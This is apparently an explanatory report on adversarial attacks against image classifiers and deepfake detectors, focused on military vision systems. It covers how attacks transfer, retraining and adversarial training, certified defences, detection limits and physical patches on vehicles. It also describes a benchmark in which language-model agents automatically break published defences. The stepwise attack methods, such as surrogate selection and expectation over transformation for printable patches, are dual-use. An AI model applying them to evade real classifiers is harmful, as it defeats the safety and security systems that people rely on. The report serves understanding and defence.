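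Every purifier in this experiment, including the surrogate, stood in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker knew everything about the target except the purifier. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the purifier's contribution. They point out that a shared classifier isn't enough for an attack to succeed, because attacks built through a simple blurring filter beat DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, only 7.4 per cent of the time, while the DDIM attack beat it 63.6 per cent of the time. The experiment didn't test a different classifier, and the success rate could be much lower with one, since simple attacks transferred poorly between ordinary classifiers in the same study. But the 80 per cent figure suggests that keeping the purifier secret may not protect a public classifier.

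### Shared pretraining and shared backbones

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separate the kinds of similarity that matter among deepfake detectors, which try to tell manipulated pictures of faces from real ones. They trained 60 detectors, covering every combination of six *backbones* (the general-purpose networks on which developers build a detector), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. The pretraining was either on ImageNet or on recognising faces. Each training set contained one of four kinds of fake, such as swapped faces, or all four together.

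The researchers altered 2,000 fake pictures so that each of 60 detectors in turn would accept them as real, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then tested the altered pictures on the other 59. They used AutoAttack, a standard battery of methods, and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that looks for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. Both attacks succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on the detectors they targeted. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time on average, and the Carlini-Wagner attack 19.5 per cent.

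The table shows how many percentage points a shared characteristic added to the success rate when the researchers held the other characteristics fixed.

| What surrogate and target shared | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Kind of fake in the training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

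The ranking depends on the attack, so no single measure of similarity between two models will predict transfer for every method. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone respond similarly to small changes, while detectors with the same training data learn similar cues. A change that has to survive rotation and noise may depend more on those cues than on the exact architecture of one network. The study did not examine the detectors' internal features, so this explanation is still a guess.

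Pretraining appears to increase transfer here, whereas Stevinson and colleagues found that it removed the shared arrangement of classes in their experiment. The two findings are compatible because they examined only the last layer. Models with the same pretraining can still have similar features in earlier layers, which an attack has to pass through first.

These results come from a single training run for each detector, and many of the detectors were poor at recognising kinds of fake they had not been trained on. Pretraining still had a large effect on both attacks. This matters because many developers start from a pretrained network that anyone can download. If an armed force adapts such a network, an enemy can build surrogates from the same starting point, even if the force keeps its own data and parameters secret.

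### When three models fail together

A defender might respond to low transfer rates by running several models and raising an alarm whenever they disagree. Suppose three models each decide whether a picture contains a tank, and an attack hides the tank from each model 60 per cent of the time. The attack succeeds without raising an alarm only if it fools all three.

If the models fail independently, an attack that fools each of three models 60 per cent of the time fools all three with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 per cent of the time. If the models always fail on the same pictures, the attack fools all three 60 per cent of the time, and the two extra models add no protection. With ten models, the attack would fool all of them 0.6 per cent of the time if failures were independent and still 60 per cent if they coincided.

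When the models' failures coincide, the defender also loses the warning that disagreement would give. With independent failures, all three models are right in 6.4 per cent of cases and all three are wrong in 21.6 per cent. They disagree in the remaining 72 per cent, so the defender soon learns that something is wrong. If their failures coincide, they never disagree, so the defender doesn't notice the fault and can't begin to diagnose or repair it.

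Real models will usually fall in between. If the failures coincide for half of the attacks and are independent for the rest, about 41 per cent pass. The example has only two possible answers, so any two models that are wrong agree. With many classes, the attack would also have to produce the same wrong label in each model. Wang and colleagues' tests, in which the attacker chose the wrong answer, suggest that this is hard to achieve against ordinary classifiers with a small change to the input.

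Taking a majority vote is worse than raising an alarm. If the three models fail independently, at least two of them miss the tank 65 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one model alone. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of voting with a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser sensor, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly. Nobody was attacking the car, but a case that was difficult for one sensor was also difficult for another.

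They still recommend combining different kinds of sensor, because a printed pattern that misleads a camera would not fool a radar. They would replace the vote with a system that tracks each object over time, so that a sensor's momentary mistake doesn't erase what the others have already detected. A defender who instead runs three image classifiers adapted from the same pretrained network should expect a result closer to 60 per cent than to 22.

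### What an attacker can know without testing on the target

Mamede and colleagues' averages apply to an attacker who picks a surrogate at random. They also calculated the success rate for an attacker who always chooses well, counting a target as beaten on a given picture if an attack built on any of the other 59 detectors worked. The rate rose to 96.4 per cent. It was still 64.5 per cent when they excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or had trained on every kind of fake the target had trained on. Some of the remaining surrogates had the same pretraining as the target, so even this figure doesn't apply to an attacker whose surrogate has nothing in common with the target.

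To reach 64.5 per cent in practice, an attacker would need feedback from the target to find out which version of each picture works. An attacker who can submit pictures to a public website may get that feedback, but one preparing for the first day of a war usually can't and has to choose one version in advance.

There is no reliable rule for choosing the surrogate. Wang and colleagues recommend one with few sensitive areas, which in their tests usually meant a strongly defended model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted attack and picked ten from across the range as surrogates. It found no clear link between a surrogate's resistance and how well attacks built on it transferred, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 for the nine attacks it tried. With only ten surrogates, the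 study could have missed a moderate relationship.

Attacks transfer well when the surrogate and the target come from the same pretrained network, were trained on similar data or use the same kind of defence, or when the attacker can change the image enough to degrade it for any model. They transfer poorly between ordinary models built separately when the change has to be small, and almost never when the attacker also needs a particular wrong answer.

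The objection's fourth step, that an attacker does not need to possess the target because attacks transfer, is therefore only partly right, since the attacker still needs to know a good deal about where the target came from. Some of this is easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers tend to converge on the same methods for a given task, so an enemy who learns that a system recognises images can be fairly sure what type of network it uses. Contracts, publications and commercial products may reveal more.

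Even with good information of this kind, an attacker can only estimate the odds that an attack will transfer. An engineer who knows a radar's wavelength can calculate the right length for foil strips before anyone drops them. An attacker with several surrogates can measure how often an attack transfers among them, but the target may be unlike any of them. When Gupta and colleagues built text attacks using pairs of models that handle both pictures and text, then tried them on 14 other models, a single attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the target.

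The defender has an advantage here because it can compare its own model directly with possible surrogates. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) accepts that nobody can test every attack on every surrogate, and proposes testing a model before release against attacks from at least three surrogates, including one whose internal representations closely resemble the model's and one whose representations do not. The defender could then estimate the risk, which an outside attacker cannot do. But the estimate would cover only the surrogates and attacks the defender thought to try, and the deepfake results show how much a different choice of either can change it.

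## How learned classifiers are repaired and whether the repairs last

A developer who discovers an attack that fools an image classifier can retrain it on that attack, train it against a whole class of attacks, or adopt a method that comes with a mathematical proof. These repairs differ widely in cost and in how much the developer can know about untried attacks.

### Retraining on a known attack

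Retraining on one discovered attack is ordinary training with a few extra pictures:

1. Collect pictures that carry the attack, and make more by applying the same pattern to other pictures.
2. Give each one its correct label.
3. Add them to the training data and continue training the existing model.
4. Test the new model on attacked pictures it has not seen, and on ordinary pictures to check that it still classifies them well.

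This needs little computing if the developer starts from the existing model. It can work well against the attack in question.

The linear classifier from earlier shows why the repair may not last. The attack raised its score by 50, from −20 to +30. Suppose retraining reverses the sign of 3,100 of its 10,000 weights and leaves the unaltered picture's score at −20. The old pattern now raises the score through 6,900 inputs and lowers it through 3,100, for a net gain of 19. The attacked picture scores −1, so the classifier labels it correctly. But the weights are as large as before, so the model is still just as sensitive to small changes in general. An attacker can repeat the calculation with the new signs and find a pattern that again adds 50. This may take seconds, as it did in Lohn's demonstration with Healy Hall.

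A programmer can often patch ordinary software by correcting a few lines and leaving the rest alone, but retraining shifts many parameters at once and may alter the model's answers to unrelated pictures. Musser and colleagues, reporting on the workshop that CSET and Stanford held in July 2022, therefore expect owners who can't fully remove a flaw to be more likely to keep the system running and concentrate on limiting the damage. Switching the model off may not be simple either, since removing one component of a complex system can affect the rest in ways that are hard to predict.

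However, the workshop's report does not support the strongest version of the objection. It doesn't treat flaws in deep networks as different in kind from other vulnerabilities. According to the report, organisations can analyse these flaws with existing methods for managing security risks, perhaps with some extensions. Most of its recommendations concern procedures, culture and awareness.

### Training against a whole class of attacks

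Adversarial training tries to reduce the general sensitivity that retraining leaves in place. The developer attacks the network again at every stage of its training:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Run projected gradient descent against the network in its present state, typically for ten steps, to find a harmful change to each picture within the budget.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
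4. Take the next batch and calculate new attacks, because the network has changed.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attacker chooses the change δ that makes the loss largest without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255, and the developer chooses the parameters that keep this largest loss small. Learning to ignore one pattern isn't enough, because the next batch contains a different one.

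In practice, step 2 only approximates the worst case, so the network learns to resist only attacks about as strong as the one used in training. Step 2 also slows training. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that with a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Training on a one-step attack would avoid most of this computation, but the network can suddenly lose its resistance to longer attacks while still withstanding the one-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong fast method collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network classified 50.45 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Only a multi-step method that needed several times as much computation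 did better in the comparison. The training loss doesn't show the problem, so developers have to test the network with a stronger attack than the one they trained it on.

### Current scores and their price

The standard public ranking of image classifiers hardened against attack is *RobustBench*. It scores each model with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, some white-box and some black-box. The table gives the highest-ranked model for each benchmark, from the comparison in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column gives the best score that any undefended model has achieved on ordinary pictures.

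| Benchmark and budget | Hardened model, attacked pictures | Hardened model, ordinary pictures | Best undefended model, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All three hardened models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's features after training.

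On CIFAR-10, the hardened model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as the best undefended one. Part of this gap comes from their different architectures, so Bunzel also compared hardened and undefended models with the same architecture where published scores were available. The hardened models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older defences that were worse than today's. One CIFAR-10 defence that mixes a hardened classifier with an ordinary one came within 4.3 points of the best undefended score.

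Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur, because it makes the model less accurate on unattacked pictures. Suppose the undefended model misclassifies every attacked picture and all mistakes are equally bad. With the figures in the table, the hardened CIFAR-10 model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7 per cent of the pictures have been attacked. The threshold is about 16 per cent for ImageNet and 32 per cent for CIFAR-100. In war the mistakes won't be equally bad, since the enemy chooses which pictures to attack, so hardening may be worthwhile at much lower rates.

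### A projected ceiling near 90 per cent

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, made by generators of varying quality. They then fitted the results to a formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training data grow, but E does not. Better artificial pictures lower E somewhat, but even with perfect ones, the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent.

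Approaching that level would take an enormous amount of computation. The team's best model reached 74 per cent after training on 300 million artificial pictures, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. They conclude that progress will have to come from better training methods and architectures.

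The team explained this ceiling with a small study in which people looked at pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool the team's best model. From their answers, the researchers estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90 per cent. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, so it was not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The realistic maximum on this benchmark is therefore about 90 per cent, compared with the present record of 75.

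The record on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, has risen by only about one percentage point since that study. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Progress may have stopped, researchers may have moved on to other problems, or both. Either way, there is no sign of the more efficient methods that Bartoldson and colleagues thought necessary.

### How thirteen defences failed

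The scores on RobustBench are more believable than most earlier ones because of a long series of failures. Typically, researchers published a defence after showing that it withstood standard attacks, and somebody else then broke it with an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. According to a 2025 paper on automating such attacks, more than thirty peer-reviewed defences have been broken this way.

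By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which were said to withstand adaptive attacks, and got past all of them. The table describes five of them.

| How the defence worked | How the attack got past it | Accuracy left |
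|---|---|---|
| Kept only the strongest signals in each layer | Averaged the slope over 20,000 slightly different copies of the picture | 0.16% |
| Rejected pictures whose scores changed when it added noise | Imitated the scores of an ordinary picture from another class, and averaged over the noise | 0% |
| Combined four measures per class and rejected unusual results | Attacked the one measure that mattered, and imitated ordinary scores | 1% |
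| Trained the network with a different loss | Attacked that loss directly | Under 0.5% |
| Took a vote among many two-class models | Removed steps that obscured the gradient, and aimed at several wrong classes | 5% |

The first of these shows a common mistake, which is to take an obstacle to standard attacks for resistance to attack in general. The network sets all but its strongest signals to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can switch many signals on or off and make the output jump. An attacker then learns almost nothing from the slope at any one point about how to change the picture. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Standard attacks left the network with 50 per cent accuracy, but the harmful pictures still existed, and an attacker could find them by averaging the slopes over a small neighbourhood. The network had also received adversarial training, and it would have resisted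 attack better with that training alone.

Some of the original claims should have raised suspicion. The voting defence was reported to be nearly 40 per cent accurate when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn every picture the same uniform grey, on which no classifier can do better than guessing, so the test attack must have missed changes that would have worked. Another defence, which compressed the picture before classifying it, offered no measurable protection. The attacker had to alter a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

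Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They found that the defences' developers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an older defence without working out how to fit it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and in all but one case the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the ideas behind the defences might still help in another form.

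A defence can withstand every attack its developers think of, pass expert review, and still fail within months against people who try harder. *RobustBench* addresses this by running the same strong attacks on every model, restricting which kinds of defence may enter, and inviting outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness, especially if developers start designing their models to withstand those attacks.

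### Language models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own attack. If this remained true, defenders would at least gain some time, since few experts can break a defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break defences unaided.

Researchers searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large public archive over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with published code. They could get the code from only 46 of the papers to run. This gave them 51 working defences, since some papers describe several or have more than one implementation. They added 24 more from a Google self-study course, whose code was written to be short and clear for teaching.

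The language model receives the defence's code, usually the paper too, and 1,000 pictures. It has to return altered versions of those pictures that stay within a fixed limit on the size of the change, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program can check this, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attack.

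General-purpose programming agents broke none of the defences. The researchers therefore built a special agent that leads the language model through the stages a human expert would follow:

1. Get the defence running, so that a picture goes in and class probabilities come out.
2. Rewrite it so that the program can calculate a gradient through every part.
3. Try a one-step attack, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
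4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

The agent cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. By the time Carlini and colleagues published the final version in July 2025, newer language models had improved the results considerably.

| Attacker | Teaching defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
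| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The failures are better evidence of problems with old software than of strong defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running, calculated a usable gradient for 22, made the one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. Half of its 40 failures came before it began an attack. None of the language models in the March 2025 version broke any of the 16 defences that used an early release of TensorFlow, a programming library, because they kept calling functions that release doesn't have.

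The results may, however, overstate how easily language models can break these defences. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving them the attack papers directly made little difference. The researchers may also have run a simplified or badly tuned version of some defences, so breaking one in this test does not prove that its best version fails.

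Nobody appears to have published scores for language models from 2026. These models program far better than those of mid-2025, and most of the recorded failures were programming failures, so 37 per cent is probably well below what they could achieve now. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated no longer holds. Automation may also help defenders, because a developer could run such an agent on a new defence for a few dollars before relying on it.

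### Defences with a proof

A proof would end this cycle for the attacks it covers. A defence is *certified* for a given picture if there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof. A model's certified accuracy can't exceed its accuracy under attack, because attacks within the budget can't change its answer on pictures that have a valid proof.

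One way to get a proof is to follow the whole range of possible inputs through the network. Suppose a unit in the first layer doubles one input and subtracts another. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, the result must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. The program passes this range to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it reaches the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within that limit can succeed.

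The ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but a program that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for anything from −0.2 to +0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, until the program cannot prove that a picture is safe even if it is. More exact methods take much more computing.

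Developers respond by training small networks whose robustness is easier to prove. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice in using a seven-layer network, whereas the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 94 layers. The paper tests perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Certification by this route is therefore still limited to small networks and, on more varied images, to very small changes.

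### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* gives a proof for a network of any size, because the proof doesn't depend on what happens inside. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ.
2. Classify all the copies and return the class that comes up most often.
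3. From the count, calculate a cautious lower estimate, p, of how often noisy copies of this picture receive that class.
4. If p is above one half, the answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than the certified radius:

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

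The proof works because noise makes nearby pictures harder to tell apart. The noisy copies of a picture form a cloud around it. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance d also moves the cloud, but if d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Even if the classifier behaved as badly as possible where the clouds differ, the winning class would keep a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. This bound stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

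With a noise level of 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.3, the winning class still gets at least 75 per cent of the votes. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture equally stays within the radius if each changes by no more than 0.64/√3,072, which is about 0.0116, or 3 of the 255 brightness levels. The usual budget of 8/255 on every value allows a distance of 1.74, nearly three times the radius.

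To certify a larger radius, the developer can add more noise or show that a larger share of the noisy copies agree. More noise obscures the picture. Noise of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white, so the developer has to train the network on noisy pictures and accept lower accuracy. Showing that a larger share agree takes a great deal of computing. If the noise is 0.5, every copy receives the same class and the developer wants 99.9 per cent confidence, 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 1.23. Using a hundred times as many copies increases the radius to about 1.91, a gain of little more than half.

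The certificate means only that the answer is stable. If the classifier confidently mistakes a truck for a tank, randomized smoothing can certify that wrong answer.

### Proofs against patches

Neither proof helps much against somebody who sticks a printed patch on an object. A patch changes few pixels, but it can change them completely. A patch covering 1 per cent of a picture of 224 × 224 pixels covers about 500 pixels, or 1,500 values. Changing each value from 0 to 1 moves the picture by a distance of √1,500, or about 39, compared with the radius of 0.64 in the example above. To certify a distance of 39 with p = 0.9, the developer would need noise of about 30, which would wipe out any picture.

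Patches are limited in a different way because they cover only one part of the picture, and a developer can base a proof on that. The classifier votes for a class using only a narrow vertical band of the picture, then moves the band one column to the right and repeats, wrapping around at the edge. A 224-column picture therefore gives 224 votes. If the band is 20 columns wide and the patch is 23, the patch can appear in at most 23 + 20 − 1 = 42 bands, so the attacker controls at most 42 votes.

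Suppose the votes are 160 for "truck" and 64 for "car". Even if the attacker moves 42 votes from "truck" to "car", "truck" still wins by 118 to 106, wherever the patch is and whatever is printed on it. If the votes had been 150 to 74, the attacker could have won by 116 to 108, and the picture would receive no certificate. Because each vote depends on less than a tenth of the picture, the classifier will make more mistakes than one that uses the whole picture. The proof also assumes a single patch of a known maximum width, and an attacker with two patches can control twice as many votes.

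### Why detection is nearly as hard

Since correct classification under attack is so difficult, many researchers have tried to build detectors, which only have to recognise that somebody has altered a picture. A detector would directly help with the test of noticing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten early detection methods and got past all of them. Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The paper concludes that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples from natural pictures do not really do so.

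Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason. Suppose a classifier with an alarm is reliable up to a distance ε. It labels ordinary pictures correctly without raising the alarm, and for any altered version within ε, it either raises the alarm or still gives the right label. Anyone who has this system can turn it into a classifier that needs no alarm and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

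1. Take the picture to be classified, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2.
2. Search all the pictures within ε/2 of it for one that does not set off the alarm.
3. Return the label of that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within range and doesn't set off the alarm. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and any picture within that distance that doesn't set off the alarm gets the right label.

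Nobody could run this search in practice. With a limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to check. The proof therefore does not rule out that a fast detector exists where no equally good fast classifier does. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, which makes it a useful check on claims about detectors. If a developer reports that a detector keeps an ImageNet classifier reliable on 80 per cent of pictures at 8/255, the claim implies that a classifier with 80 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255 is possible in principle, while the best on RobustBench has 62 per cent. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most likely, their developers had tested them against weak attacks.

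### How a designer knows that a repair is general

Monopulse was a general repair, because its algebra covers every attack that only varies the strength of a signal from one point. Retraining a classifier on a known attack is not general in this way. Adversarial training is meant to cover a whole class of attacks and largely seems to, but the developer's only evidence is that strong attacks have failed so far. This evidence gets stronger as more people try to break the model, but a single new attack can still show that the defense fails. Because hardened models tend to share weaknesses, that attack may work on more than one of them.

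Certified defences come closest to giving a developer the kind of knowledge a radar designer has, because a valid proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of. But each certificate applies to only one picture, whereas the algebra of monopulse applies to every target the radar will ever track. Before fielding the classifier, the developer can only estimate how many pictures will receive a certificate, and the estimate is good only if the test pictures resemble those the classifier will be given in use.

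The two kinds of proof also differ in how well they match what an enemy can do. A jammer with one antenna is confined to one point, and escaping that limit takes a cross-eye jammer, which has tight tolerances. For image classifiers, researchers chose budgets such as 8/255 because small changes are hard to see and convenient to calculate with, but somebody painting a vehicle can ignore those limits with no extra effort. The proof against patches is more like the radar case because it starts from something physical that a defender might be able to estimate, the size of the largest patch an enemy could attach without anyone noticing.

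## Attacks that have to pass through a real camera, microphone or radar

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker edited the file that the classifier read. A pattern painted on a vehicle has to reach the classifier through a camera, which takes each new picture from a distance and angle the defender chooses, in whatever light there is.

### What a camera does to a pattern

Distance probably does the most damage. A patch of width *w* seen from a distance *R* spans about

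n = w / (R·θ)

pixels, where θ is the angle that one pixel covers, in radians. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed a patch of 200 × 160 pixels and specified a printed width of about 1.2 metres, to fit a car's roof. A wide-angle drone camera might have a θ of 0.0009. From 30 metres the patch would span about 44 of the camera's pixels, and from 120 metres only 11. Each camera pixel would then average more than 300 pixels of the design. Where the design needs a bright spot beside a dark one, the camera records grey.

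A flat patch looks narrower when seen from an angle, and at 60 degrees off the perpendicular it appears half as wide. Sun and shade change its brightness. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, so attackers add a penalty for unprintable colours to the calculation that designs the patch, and usually another for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The second penalty needs tuning. In a digital test by Woo and Lee, a patch designed without it reduced the detector's confidence by 33 per cent. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to 81 per cent, but a heavy one smoothed the pattern so much that the reduction fell to 47 per cent.

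Sensor noise may matter less, at least for patches, because random changes mostly cancel each other out. Very faint patterns are more delicate.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker can prepare for all this by designing one pattern for many conditions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the standard method, *expectation over transformation*, which looks for

max over δ of the average over t of L( f(t(x + δ)), y )

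Here *t* is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change of brightness. The other symbols have the same meaning as in adversarial training. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the range of distances, angles and lighting that the pattern should survive.
2. Draw several conditions at random and simulate how the pattern would look in each.
3. Compute the gradient for each simulated view and average the results.
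4. Adjust the pattern slightly, draw new conditions and repeat.

If brightening one spot raises the loss by 3 in a close view but lowers it by 2.5 in a distant one, its average effect is 0.25. Another spot that adds 1 up close and 0.8 from afar averages 0.9, so the method favours it despite its smaller effect up close. The method's best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

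As in barrage jamming, the attacker gives up strength in any one condition to have some effect across a chosen range. The method does not cover conditions outside that range, and *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) found that some transformations still defeated patterns made this way. The paper proposes optimising for the worst condition instead of the average.

Simulating more conditions doesn't always help. When Woo and Lee added rain, fog, snow and other weather to the simulation, their roof patch reduced the detector's confidence by 54 per cent instead of 73. They conclude that simulated weather doesn't improve the attack. But their other measure, detection accuracy, was slightly lower with the weather-trained patches, which suggests a slight improvement.

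### RAND's patches on a Jeep

For their 2022 report, Zhang and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from American cameras, radar and listening equipment. They had a Jeep Wrangler driven around a remote property with dense foliage and exposed high desert. A professional drone photographer filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed patches on the vehicle or along its route.

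The test ran the video through three *object detectors*, networks that draw a box around each object and label it. Conditions favoured the attacker, who had full knowledge of each detector and had designed the patches to be printable and to work at different scales. In a digital trial, the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three.

In the field, the patches worked only up to about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. At 100 feet, for example, a patch made a detector register the Jeep as two separate objects.

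Different scenery may explain part of the gap between the two trials. The digital trial pasted patches onto pictures from the detectors' own training collections. Two of the detectors had not been trained for desert scenes, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often misclassified the vehicle as a building even without a patch. Zhang and colleagues give no detection rates for the flights, so the 100-foot limit is an observation about one camera and one set of patches.

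A patch on a vehicle's roof takes up the same share of the vehicle's pixels at any distance. A camera that zooms in enough to recognise a distant vehicle also magnifies the patch, so the inference that an enemy would need patches the size of football fields to hide something from a distant aircraft seems too strong. The difficulty for the attacker is that the patch may cover very few pixels. If the whole vehicle spans 20 pixels, a patch a quarter of its length spans five, and the pattern has to be very coarse.

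Woo and Lee report that patches on car roofs had an effect from higher up, reducing the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level at about 40 metres. From a drone at 60 metres, the range was 21 to 75 per cent. Their table of field results cites an experiment from 2022, so the flights may be older than the paper. They attacked only one detector, an old one whose workings they knew completely.

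Their results also show that digital tests predict field results poorly. Strips laid on the ground around the car worked best in digital tests, but the roof patch worked better outdoors, probably because it stays aligned with the car as it moves. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut detection accuracy from 56 to 20 per cent, while the optimised patch cut it to 6 per cent. The published field results include no random pattern, so part of the patch's effect outdoors may come simply from covering the roof.

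### Would a patch reveal the vehicle every 3.3 seconds?

Zhang and colleagues add that even a patch with 99 per cent success would fail to hide a moving vehicle, because the detector would identify it once every 3.3 seconds. That is the average interval for a 1 per cent failure rate at 30 frames per second. They state in a note to the report that they assume errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

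That assumption is unrealistic because a patch that works in one frame will most likely work in the next. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour moves 28 centimetres between frames, and the light and the drone's position hardly change. Suppose, at the other extreme, that conditions change only every ten seconds, and the patch either works or fails for the whole of each period.

| | Independent errors | Errors in ten-second blocks |
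|---|---|---|
| Share of frames that reveal the vehicle | 1% | 1% |
| Average interval between exposures | 3.3 seconds | About 17 minutes |
| Chance of staying hidden for five minutes | Practically zero | 74% |
| Typical length of an exposure | One frame | 300 frames |

So the vehicle could cross the camera's field of view unseen most of the time. Correlation also has a disadvantage for the attacker, shown in the last row. Zhang and colleagues say a detection every 3.3 seconds is enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle, but an isolated detection looks much like a false alarm. If the tracking software required three detections in a row, independent errors would produce them about once every nine hours, but a ten-second exposure would produce them immediately.

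The Jeep trial suggests that errors are strongly correlated, since altitude largely decided whether the patches worked. A drone that stayed at 200 feet would have seen the Jeep most of the time, however well the patch performed at 50 feet. How long a vehicle can hide therefore depends less on the frame rate than on how often the defender's viewpoint changes and whether it moves outside the range the attacker planned for.

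### Traffic signs and cars that remember

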